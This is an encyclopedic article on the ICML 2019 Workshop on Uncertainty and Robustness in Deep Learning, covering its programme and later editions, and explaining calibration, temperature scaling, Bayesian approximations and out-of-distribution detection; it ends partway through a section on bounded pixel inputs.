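# The ICML 2019 Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning

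## The 2019 workshop and its case for studying uncertainty and robustness together

The ICML 2019 Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning was a one-day event in Long Beach, California, on Friday 14 June 2019. It was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences. The workshop covered both uncertainty and robustness as parts of the reliability of deep neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting many layers of numerical weights to fit examples. Researchers who study uncertainty want a network's output to show how likely the network is to be wrong, while those who study robustness want the network to keep giving right answers when its inputs change.

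In their call for papers for ICML (2019), the organizers gave the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits and "may assign high confidence predictions to cat images". Such a network gives each image ten probabilities, one per digit, which add up to 1. It predicts the digit with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Because it has no output for "this is not a digit", it must classify a cat picture as some digit. Its confidence will be at least 10%, since ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be lower than that. A confidence near 10% would do little harm, since an operator could set the system to ignore any prediction below, say, 50%. But ordinary training uses only pictures of digits and does not limit the confidence for a cat, which may be 99%.

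A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Predictive uncertainty is the degree of doubt in a model's output for a given input, and it can be measured by low confidence or by disagreement among several networks.

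The cat picture is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a source other than the training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A postal service might train a digit reader on American envelopes and then run it on European ones, where many writers put a bar through the 7. Every image would still have a correct digit label, but the mix of shapes would differ. Common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, change an image without anyone intending to cause an error. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to cause an error, usually by computing which pixels to alter.

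### Organizers and programme

Five researchers organized the workshop: Yixuan (Sharon) Li of Facebook AI, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of Google DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, and Justin Gilmer of Google Brain. They invited papers of up to four pages, not counting references and supplementary material, by 30 April 2019, and planned to send decisions by 15 May. Authors did not have to hide their names from reviewers. The call for papers set a deadline of 30 May for final versions, but the organizers' instructions to accepted authors, *Camera-ready Submission* (2019), listed 5 June. Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards.

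The accepted papers were numbered 1 to 53. Papers 1 to 6 were ten-minute contributed talks, including two minutes for questions. Papers 7 to 53 were one-minute spotlights, ideally with one or two slides each. All authors could also show posters at both poster sessions. The ICML (2019) workshop book has the full schedule.

| Time | Session | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Welcome | Yixuan Li | |
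| 8:40 | Spotlights | Authors of papers 7 to 53 | |
| 9:30 | Keynote | Max Welling | A Bayesian approach to deep learning |
| 10:00 | Posters | All authors | |
| 11:00 | Keynote | Kilian Weinberger | Calibration and fairness |
| 11:30 | Contributed talk | Andriushchenko | High confidence far from the training data |
| 11:40 | Contributed talk | Madras | Detecting predictions that the training data do not settle |
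| 11:50 | Contributed talk | Ahmad | Noise resistance of networks with few active units |
| 12:00 | Keynote | Suchi Saria | Safety of black-box predictors |
| 2:00 | Contributed talk | Kirichenko, Izmailov, Wilson | Making Bayesian methods practical for large networks |
| 2:10 | Contributed talk | Yao | A comparison of ten Bayesian methods |
| 2:20 | Contributed talk | Foong | Overconfidence in gaps between training data |
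| 2:30 | Keynote | Dawn Song | Adversarial machine learning |
| 3:30 | Keynote | Terrance Boult | Unknown inputs and adversarial examples |
| 4:00 | Panel | Welling, Weinberger, Boult, Song | |
| 5:00 | Posters | All authors | |

The workshop's ICML 2019 home page lists the five organizers under the heading "Invited Speakers", but according to the schedule, none of them gave a keynote.

Judging by the abstracts, the contributed talks leaned towards uncertainty, with five of the six dealing with confidence, Bayesian estimates or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Only Ahmad's was mainly about robustness, in this case keeping a network accurate when its inputs contain random noise. Most of the discussion of attackers was in the keynotes by Song and Boult.

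Dietterich moderated the panel. Saria, the only keynote speaker not on it, had a talk at the same hour in another workshop. The written record of the discussion, including the page for ICML's *Panel Discussion*, gives only the participants' names. For the rest of the day, the list of recorded events from ICML (2019) includes all five keynotes, the six contributed talks and the spotlight session. The workshop book has abstracts for the six contributed talks but for only three of the keynotes, those by Welling, Weinberger and Boult. It lists the spotlight presenters by surname only, without their papers' titles.

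### What the organizers asked for

The organizers named four areas in which the field needed a deeper technical understanding:

1. learning algorithms that are robust to changes in the distribution of inputs;
2. ways to estimate and calibrate a network's confidence;
3. methods that improve robustness to adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions;
4. applications in which uncertainty matters, such as robotics, self-driving cars and medical imaging.

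Below these, the organizers listed eight topics. Calibration, security and applications each had an entry, and OOD and anomaly detection shared one. Another entry covered robustness to corruptions, adversarial perturbations and distribution shift, and another covered the different types of uncertainty and of robustness. The organizers also invited papers on open-set recognition, which means classifying known classes while rejecting inputs from classes never seen in training. The other topic was probabilistic neural networks, "Bayesian and non-Bayesian". An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, while a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution.

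The organizers' call blurs the distinction between uncertainty and robustness by giving the detection of OOD inputs as an example of robustness to a changed input distribution. Flagging a barred 7 as unusual is a matter of uncertainty, but a digit classifier is robust in the stricter sense only if it reads the 7 correctly. The wording also differs slightly between the call, which refers to "non-adversarial" corruptions, and the description on the ICML page for *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, which refers to "common" ones.

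### From 2018 to 2021

The workshop had a predecessor in "Uncertainty in Deep Learning", a day-long workshop on 10 August 2018 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI, 2018). Its organizers invited papers on nine topics, including robustness to distribution shift. Most of the others concerned producing or using uncertainty estimates, for instance in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people should label next. The schedule had the same emphasis. Volodymyr Kuleshov spoke on calibrated uncertainty and Zoubin Ghahramani on uncertainty and probabilities. Sergey Levine's talk on reinforcement learning was the only one with "robustness" in its title, and no title mentioned adversarial attacks.

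The 2019 workshop was the first under the joint title and the first at ICML, but whether it was the first edition depends on whether the 2018 UAI meeting counts. Lakshminarayanan's biography on a Berkeley Lab tutorial page, *Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dustin Tran and Jasper Snoek (Google Brain)*, lists workshops on "Uncertainty and Robustness in deep learning" for 2018, 2019 and 2020, which apparently includes the UAI meeting in the same series.

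The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition also paired the two topics that month, in a workshop with nearly the same name. Its papers appear in CVF's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Visual Learning* (2019). The organizers subordinated robustness to uncertainty more than ICML's did. In their call on EasyChair (2019), a conference submission site, they listed defence against adversarial attacks as one use of uncertainty quantification.

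The table compares the topic lists of the four editions, counting the UAI workshop as one.

| Topic | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian and other probabilistic networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution shift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active learning and Bayesian optimization | Yes | No | No | No |
| OOD detection and open-set recognition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
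| Adversarial robustness | No | Yes | Only its links to OOD generalization | Only its links to OOD generalization |
| Security | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model misspecification | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New datasets and test protocols | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2020 edition took place online. *Call for Papers* (Lakshminarayanan, 2020) listed five research areas. Detecting changes in the data was now a separate area from OOD generalization, which means predicting correctly despite such changes, and this removed the ambiguity about detection. The kinds of shift included adversarial changes along with temporal, geographical, hardware and image-quality ones. Benchmark datasets and protocols became their own area. Jasper Snoek replaced Gilmer among the organizers, who extended the deadline from 22 May to 14 June.

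For ICML 2021, the organizers kept the topic list almost unchanged but added causal mechanisms to the research areas. They hoped that a network relying on causes would perform better under distribution shift than one relying on incidental patterns in its training data. Silvia Chiappa of DeepMind and Sebastian Nowozin of Microsoft Research joined the team, bringing it to seven.

### The argument for a joint field

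The organizers did not explicitly say why uncertainty and robustness should be studied together. The reconstruction below starts from statements in the ICML call, but the steps are not the organizers' own.

1. A model in use meets inputs unlike its training data. The organizers wrote that anomalies are frequent in deployment.
2. On each such input, the model avoids harm if its prediction is right, or if its confidence is low enough that a person or a backup system takes over.
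3. No method makes every prediction right. Some inputs, such as the cat picture, have no right answer among the classes available.
4. No method lowers confidence on every wrong prediction and on no right ones. A model with low confidence on everything unfamiliar would hand much of its work back to people.
5. Each ability therefore covers failures of the other, and researchers should develop and test the two together.

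A little arithmetic makes the fifth step more exact. The dangerous errors are those with a confidence above the threshold for human review, and their rate is a product:

P(wrong and confident) = P(wrong) × P(confident | wrong)

Work on robustness lowers P(wrong), while work on uncertainty lowers P(confident | wrong). Suppose a digit reader accepts any reading whose confidence is above a threshold. If it misreads 20 of every 100 blurred images and is above the threshold on half of those, it accepts ten misreadings. Halving either probability reduces that number to five, and halving both reduces it to two or three.

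This shows that both abilities matter, but not that the same researchers should study them, since two separate groups could each halve one factor. The case for studying them together requires the factors to interact, which they may well do. For example, a training method could remove the easy errors and leave those on which the network is most confident. P(wrong) would then fall while P(confident | wrong) rose, and only an experiment that measured both would reveal it. Researchers can also apply techniques from one area to the other. According to the abstract in the ICML workshop book, Andriushchenko's talk presented a method similar to adversarial training, which researchers developed to resist attacks, and used it to lower a network's confidence far from the training data.

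A model with perfect calibration may still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a classifier gives every digit a probability of 10%, whatever the image. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, it is right 10% of the time, so its calibration is perfect, but it is useless. If anything, this example supports the claim that a model needs both abilities. It also exposes a gap in the second step of the argument, which treats a model that is always in doubt as harmless. A patient whose scan the system does not read still needs a diagnosis, so a complete version of the argument has to include a penalty for every case that goes back to a person.

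Calibration also depends on the data. A digit reader that is well calibrated on American envelopes may be overconfident on European ones. Anyone who measures calibration only on data like the training set learns little about calibration under the conditions that motivated the workshop.

Attackers are a more serious difficulty for the argument. Robustness to random noise depends on how often the network errs, on average, over random changes δ to an image x, while robustness to an attacker depends on the worst case, whether any change δ below a given size causes an error. If one in a million possible small changes to an image causes an error, random noise will almost never produce such a change, but an attacker with a good search method needs to find only one.

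An attacker can also search for an input that the network misreads with high confidence. In the blurred-image example, half of the misreadings had low confidence and went to a person. If an attacker aims for high confidence, that share could fall towards zero, and the second safeguard would fail together with the first. Boult's keynote abstract describes an attack of this kind from Boult's own research, which works against OpenMax, Boult's earlier method for rejecting unknown inputs. The fifth step is therefore plausible for errors that arise by chance but needs separate evidence for errors that an attacker has engineered.

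Defenders of the joint programme can answer that protection against the worst case includes protection against random changes, since if no change of a given size can make a network err, no random change of that size can either. This answer is only partial. Fog or blur often alters an image far more than the small perturbations that researchers use to define attacks, and a guarantee for small changes does not extend to large ones.

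### Two neighbouring workshops

The organizers of the Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning, held at ICML the same day, divided the subject differently. The workshop's description in ICML's *Workshops* (2019) begins with adversaries who want to manipulate a model, and the organizers hoped to agree on a rigorous framework for formulating attacks. They also dealt with secrecy, which was not a concern of the uncertainty and robustness workshop. One of their talks was about stealing a model's weights.

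A third workshop, Understanding and Improving Generalization in Deep Learning, was about why networks perform well on data they have not seen. Its seven research areas included robustness to distribution shift, mathematical bounds on error, and the effects of different training methods. Calibration and OOD detection, which neither workshop's description mentions, set the programme in Hall B apart more than robustness did.

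Some people and papers nevertheless appeared at more than one workshop. Song helped organize both other workshops and gave a keynote in Hall B. Madras's contributed talk, written with James Atwood and Alex D'Amour, also appeared as a poster at the generalization workshop, as did "Natural Adversarial Examples", a paper by Hendrycks and four colleagues.

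## Calibration and Bayesian estimates of uncertainty

To check whether a classifier is calibrated, a researcher has to estimate how often it is right at each level of confidence. A finite test set may contain only one prediction with a confidence of exactly 80%, or none. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

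ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions and nₘ is the number in bin m.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. On 60 of them its confidence is 95%, but only 48 (80%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 65%, and 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

An ECE of zero does not guarantee calibration for every kind of input, because errors within a bin can cancel out. The 40 predictions at 65% might consist of 20 about men, of which 18 are right, and 20 about women, of which 8 are right. The bin would still have 26 correct predictions and a gap of zero, although the classifier is right 90% of the time for men and 40% for women.

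### Weinberger's keynote and temperature scaling

Kilian Weinberger's keynote, "On Calibration and Fairness", combined two lines of research from Cornell University. According to the abstract in the ICML workshop book, deep networks tend to be "highly mis-calibrated", but this is easy to fix.

The evidence comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, including Weinberger. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, a much more accurate design from 2015, had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

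Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, though they did not claim to have shown causation. Their explanation is that training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, and once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce this quantity further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities for those images were getting worse.

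Their repair, temperature scaling, works on the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a number T:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of about 0.94 at T = 1. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.74. Dividing by a positive number does not change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. An engineer chooses the T that gives the best probabilities on a held-out set of labelled examples, without changing the network's weights.

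On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. It did not help on Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already only 0.85%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, multiplies the logits by a full matrix. For the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, this means fitting about 10,000 numbers to 5,000 held-out images, and the ResNet's ECE rose to 25.49%. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so its success suggests that most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence. It also requires the held-out examples to resemble the data in use, so a model can become miscalibrated again under distribution shift.

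### Calibration across groups

The second half of Weinberger's abstract repeats, almost word for word, the main claims of *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017). The paper is about tools that estimate each person's probability of an outcome, such as committing another crime. If such a tool is not calibrated within each racial group, a score of 60% means different things for defendants of different races, and a judge has a reason to consider race when reading it.

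A second notion of fairness, equalized odds, requires every group to have the same false-positive rate (FP) and the same false-negative rate (FN). Here, FP is the average score of people whose true outcome is negative, and FN is the average of one minus the score among people whose true outcome is positive.

Calibration ties the two rates together. Among people with a score of h, a share h is positive and a share 1 − h is negative. Each negative person adds h to the false-positive total, and each positive person adds 1 − h to the false-negative total. Both totals come to h(1 − h) per person. If μ is the group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are positive, then:

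(1 − μ) × FP = μ × FN

The false-negative rate (FN) equals the false-positive rate (FP) in a group with a base rate of 50%, but is four times FP in a group with a base rate of 20%. Both rates can match across the two groups only if the classifier is perfect, so that all the rates are zero. An imperfect classifier can still match one of them. For example, if FN is 0.4 in both groups, FP is 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

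Even this single match requires making predictions worse for one group. Suppose that the best available classifier has an FN of 0.4 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The first group's FN can't be lowered, so the second's has to rise to 0.4. The algorithm of Pleiss and colleagues picks members of the second group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of 20%. Giving everyone in the group that score would produce an FN of 0.8, so the share whose scores must be replaced is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or one in three.

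A cleverer algorithm could choose those people less arbitrarily, but it could not reduce the errors, because the equation above determines a group's FP once the group's classifier is calibrated and its FN is fixed.

The three experiments in the paper had mixed results. When predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, the researchers could equalize FN between men and women, but the gap in FP grew. When predicting heart disease, they equalized a weighted sum of the two errors between middle-aged and older patients with little loss in performance, because the sums were nearly equal to begin with. For COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, they could not equalize even FP alone, because raising the FP of white defendants to that of African-American defendants would have required a classifier worse than one that gives every white defendant the same score.

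The result also limits the easy fix from the first half of the keynote, because recalibrating each group changes its scores and can break an equality of errors that someone has already imposed. Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing either calibration or equal errors in most practical settings. They see better data or more informative inputs for the disadvantaged group as the most meaningful improvement. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) found the same trade-off in a later method, FairDream, which favoured equalized odds at the expense of equal calibration.

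### Why Bayesian networks need approximation

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of one trained network. In the average that a Bayesian neural network takes, each setting of the weights w counts in proportion to how well it fits the data D and a prior distribution p(w):

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The distribution p(w | D) is the posterior. When many different networks fit the data equally well, their predictions for a new input x may disagree, and their average prediction will reflect that uncertainty.

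Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a network of useful size. Trying every combination of ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and image classifiers have millions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating a path through the space of weights. Researchers often treat its results as the correct answer for small networks, but it is too slow for large ones.

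Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible. The mean-field version treats every weight as independent of the others. This keeps the calculation manageable, because a network with 36 million weights has about 650 trillion pairs of weights, and the method would otherwise have to store a correlation for each pair.

### Foong and colleagues on gaps in the data

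In their talk, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) examined a drawback of assuming that a network's weights are independent. They trained small networks on noisy points from a sine wave, with two clusters of inputs and nothing between them. HMC gave small uncertainty at the clusters and larger uncertainty in the gap, while mean-field variational inference gave about the same uncertainty in both places. Since both methods used the same network, the failure came from the mean-field approximation.

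They proved part of the reason for a network with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights Wᵢ. The variance of its output is:

Var[y(x)] = Σᵢ Var[Wᵢ] φ(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

Here aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, φ is the unit's activation function, and b is a constant. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, every term in the sum is convex (bowl-shaped) in x, so the sum is convex too. Between two points, a convex function never rises above the higher of its two end values, so the network cannot be more uncertain in the middle of a gap than at its more uncertain edge.

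A second argument uses an example to cover uncertain input weights. A network that fits both clusters but varies between them must offset a change in one weight with changes in others. Independent weights cannot do this, so any variation between the clusters also worsens the fit at the clusters.

Foong and colleagues compared this with the linearised Laplace approximation, a technique from the early 1990s. It starts from an ordinary trained network and fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights that includes the correlations between them. It then treats the output as a linear function of the weights, which gives a formula for the output's uncertainty.

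To test on real data, they sorted each dataset by one input variable at a time, held out the middle third and trained on the rest. The table gives results on the naval dataset, which contains measurements of a ship's propulsion system, for networks with one hidden layer and tanh activation. The score is the average test log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the true answer, so higher is better.

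| Method | Random test points | Middle third held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.48 | −260.25 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| Variational inference with correlations | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Linearised Laplace | 6.40 | −15.66 |

The mean-field method was among the better methods on random test points but the worst in the gap. Linearised Laplace did not collapse as badly, though its score still fell by 22. Variational inference with correlations did best in the gap but fitted the ordinary test points poorly, probably because it is hard to optimize. The large failures came from only two of the nine datasets, naval and energy. On the rest, the mean-field and Laplace methods performed comparably. The computation Laplace needs grows with the cube of the number of weights, which limits its use on large networks.

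A follow-up, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found the same problem with five-dimensional inputs. Mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off units at random, were often more confident between clusters than at them. For deeper networks, the follow-up proved that a suitable mean-field distribution exists if the network is wide enough, but in experiments training still produced too little uncertainty between clusters.

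### Yao and colleagues on misleading scores

In the test on the naval data, the overconfident method could be identified by its log-likelihood. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, showed that an overconfident method can also score well on this measure. They compared eight approximate Bayesian methods and two non-Bayesian ones, dropout and ensembles of separately trained networks, using HMC as the reference.

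The first regression task used noisy points from the curve y = 0.1x³, with no training inputs between −1 and 1. HMC gave wide uncertainty in the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, one of the approximate methods, predicted the same average curve with much less uncertainty. On test points spread evenly from −4 to 4, it scored −0.25 and HMC scored −0.42, so the worse approximation had the better score. The true curve happens to run smoothly through the gap, close to the average prediction, and HMC scored lower because it also gave probability to other curves.

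The second task used a wavier curve, with only two training points in the middle region. Here the scores were a better guide. The table shows six of the eleven results. Coverage is the share of test points inside the model's 95% intervals, so it should be 95%.

| Method | Test log-likelihood | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
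| Black-box alpha-divergence | −5.41 | 78% | 6.57 |
| Ensemble | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Bayes by Backprop (mean-field) | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |

The ranking is imperfect even here. Stochastic gradient HMC, which uses small batches of data, scored slightly above the reference, although its intervals were much wider. Black-box alpha-divergence scored above the ensemble, although the ensemble had better coverage and far narrower intervals. Methods designed to capture correlations between weights did not reliably come closer to HMC. Yao and colleagues suggest that the true posteriors in these small problems lacked such correlations.

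Log-likelihood is a reasonable way to choose a model for data like the test set, and Yao and colleagues accept that use. They object to treating a high score as evidence that a method has approximated the posterior well. A poor score may come from a bad approximation or from a model that does not suit the data, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. All their tasks had one or two input variables, which made the comparison with HMC possible but leaves open how the ten methods rank on large networks.

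### Izmailov and colleagues on inference in a subspace

Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, made large networks manageable by reducing the number of dimensions. They fixed a good set of weights ŵ and allowed changes only along a few directions, the columns of a matrix P:

w = ŵ + Pz

If z has five components, a sampler has to explore five dimensions, even in a network with 36 million weights. Each sampled z gives a complete network, and the method averages the networks' predictions.

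The choice of directions affects accuracy. Random directions take almost no computation to generate, but the resulting networks are too similar to one another. The researchers' preferred method continues training at a high learning rate, saves the weights after each pass through the data and finds the main directions in which they moved. For their largest network, finding these directions took four minutes on a laptop, compared with about eight hours to train the network on a graphics processor. A third option uses a curve of good solutions between two separately trained networks, which takes about three times as much computation as training one. On CIFAR-100, a 164-layer network reached 80.17% accuracy with random directions, 80.54% with directions from training and 81.55% with the curve.

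With so few free parameters and so many images, the posterior in the subspace shrinks almost to a point, so averaging over it achieves nothing. Izmailov and colleagues therefore raised the likelihood to the power 1/T, which weakens the influence of the data. This T is separate from the T in temperature scaling. They used T = 5,000 for the random and training directions, so the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 together count for about as much as ten would in the standard formula. The method uses Bayesian inference, but T, which is tuned on held-out data, largely determines how uncertain its predictions are.

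Their results also allow a comparison with temperature scaling, the simpler repair from Weinberger's keynote, which fits one number after training. For the 36-million-weight network on CIFAR-100, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.668 without correction, 0.613 with temperature scaling, and 0.605 with the best subspace method. Temperature scaling thus achieved most of the improvement. Subspace inference had clearer benefits in regression. On the elevators dataset, 95% intervals from subspace sampling contained 94% of the test points, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

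### Welling's keynote on the functional neural process

All three talks started from a prior on the weights. Max Welling questioned that choice in his keynote, "A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Deep Learning (without GPs)". It is easier to say in advance that similar inputs should have related labels than to say what value is plausible for one weight among millions. Gaussian processes, the "GPs" of the title, already use similarity in this way, but the computation they require generally grows with the cube of the number of data points.

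The model in the keynote was the functional neural process, which Louizos, Schutte and colleagues (2019), in *The Functional Neural Process*, describe in full. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A neural network maps the new input, and each example in a reference set of training data, to a point in a space of 32 dimensions.
2. The model links the new input to each reference example at random, with probability exp(−τd²/2), where d is the distance between their points and τ controls how quickly the probability falls.
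3. It combines information from the linked examples and their labels into a hidden variable, from which it predicts the new label.
4. It repeats the random steps and averages the predictions.

An input far from every reference example usually has no links to them. The hidden variable then follows a fixed default distribution, and the prediction no longer depends on the input. This design encourages uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Louizos and colleagues proved that the construction is equivalent to some Bayesian model with a prior on global parameters, but users don't have to specify that prior.

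The image experiments used 300 reference examples and tested whether predictions were less certain for images from other datasets. The measure was the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a more uncertain prediction than a random familiar one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this averaged 89.9% for an ordinary network, 94.0% for a variational Bayesian network and 93.7% for the functional neural process. A variant of the functional neural process that also uses the new input's position directly reached 94.9%. Test error was 7.2% for both versions of the functional neural process and 6.9% for the ordinary network.

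The results support the abstract's claim of "more robust uncertainty estimates" against the ordinary network, but only weakly against the variational one, where the differences are within the reported margins of error. The advantage also varied by dataset. On photographs of house numbers, the variant scored 89.8%, below the ordinary network's 93.1%.

### Later use, including in language models

ECE and temperature scaling remained standard tools after the workshop. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes ECE as the common measure and uses temperature scaling as a baseline. This corrects each model's general level of confidence, which makes other differences in calibration between models easier to see. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) studies the mathematical properties of temperature scaling and cites Guo and colleagues.

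Language models use the same formula for another purpose. Their logits score each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and dividing the logits by a larger T before sampling makes the text more varied. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the third token's probability from about 2% to 10%. A value of T that gives good text may not give calibrated probabilities.

Measuring a language model's calibration also requires deciding what counts as one prediction. "Paris" and "It is Paris" are different strings but the same answer, so the probability of either string understates the model's confidence in the answer. One solution is to sample ten answers, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. ECE can then be computed as before. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* cites work on this semantic calibration, along with several variants of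 temperature scaling, including one that chooses a separate T for each input.

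## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Even a well-calibrated digit classifier has no correct label for a cat photo, so a safe system has to detect that the photo is unlike its training data. The workshop organizers listed three versions of this task in their call for papers: out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, anomaly detection and open-set recognition.

OOD detection depends on where an input comes from, while open-set recognition depends on whether its class is known. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) defines anomaly detection as identifying unusual samples in data. Most anomaly detection methods learn a compact description of normal data without class labels. The table applies all three terms to a system that reads digits.

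| Input | OOD detection | Anomaly detection | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter b | Flag | Flag | Reject |
| A cat photo | Flag | Flag | Reject |
| A badly written 7 from the usual source | Accept | Flag if unusual enough | Classify as 7 |

OOD detection differs from open-set recognition in that an OOD detector should flag a barred 7 from a European envelope, while an open-set classifier should read it as a 7. Researchers often use the terms loosely, and the same method can serve for more than one task. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers these tasks together.

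### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, with higher scores for inputs that seem less familiar. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which was also used in the tests of the functional neural process. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than OOD ones.

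AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a classifier is far too confident. Maksym Andriushchenko's contributed talk was a short version of *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, in which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured an AUROC of 0.996 when using low confidence as the sign of an OOD input. Yet the network's average confidence on the photographs was 49%, and on one of them it was 99.6%, so an operator who accepted every prediction above 50% would have accepted that photograph as a digit.

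### Why confidence rises far from the data

Foong's talk dealt with overconfidence between clusters of training data. Hein and colleagues studied inputs far from all the training data and proved that almost any network with ReLU units becomes fully confident on them. The proof has four steps.

1. As long as the same ReLU units stay active, meaning that their inputs are positive, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant: its logits are Vx + a. Each pattern of active units applies within one flat-sided region of the input space, and the number of regions is finite.
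2. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. After finitely many crossings, the ray stays in a single region for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of the matrix V. The gap between the logits of classes k and l is α(vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ). If k is the class with the largest vₖ · x, its lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to α.
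4. The confidence in class k is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the gaps grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The result holds for almost every x, provided that V has no two identical rows in any region. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest vₖ · x, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of them. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak, because two identical rows would mean that the gap between two classes stayed constant throughout a region. Even then, the result would fail only for inputs in that region.

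In a network with one input x and two classes, confidence can quickly approach 1 as x grows. If the logits are 2x and −x, the gap between them is 3x, and the confidence at x = 1 is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. At x = 10, the confidence differs from 1 by about one part in ten trillion.

Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger values of x. With T = 10, the confidence at x = 10 falls to 0.95, but at x = 100 it is again almost 1.

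Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also considered, do not have this flaw. Their logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink as the input gets farther from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero and every class gets about the same probability. Welling's functional neural process has a similar safeguard, because distant inputs lose their links to the reference examples. Hein and colleagues left proving such a guarantee for a class of neural networks as an open problem.

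### Bounded pixels and the training remedy

Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far along a ray. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to images or explain why a network is confident about a particular cat photo.

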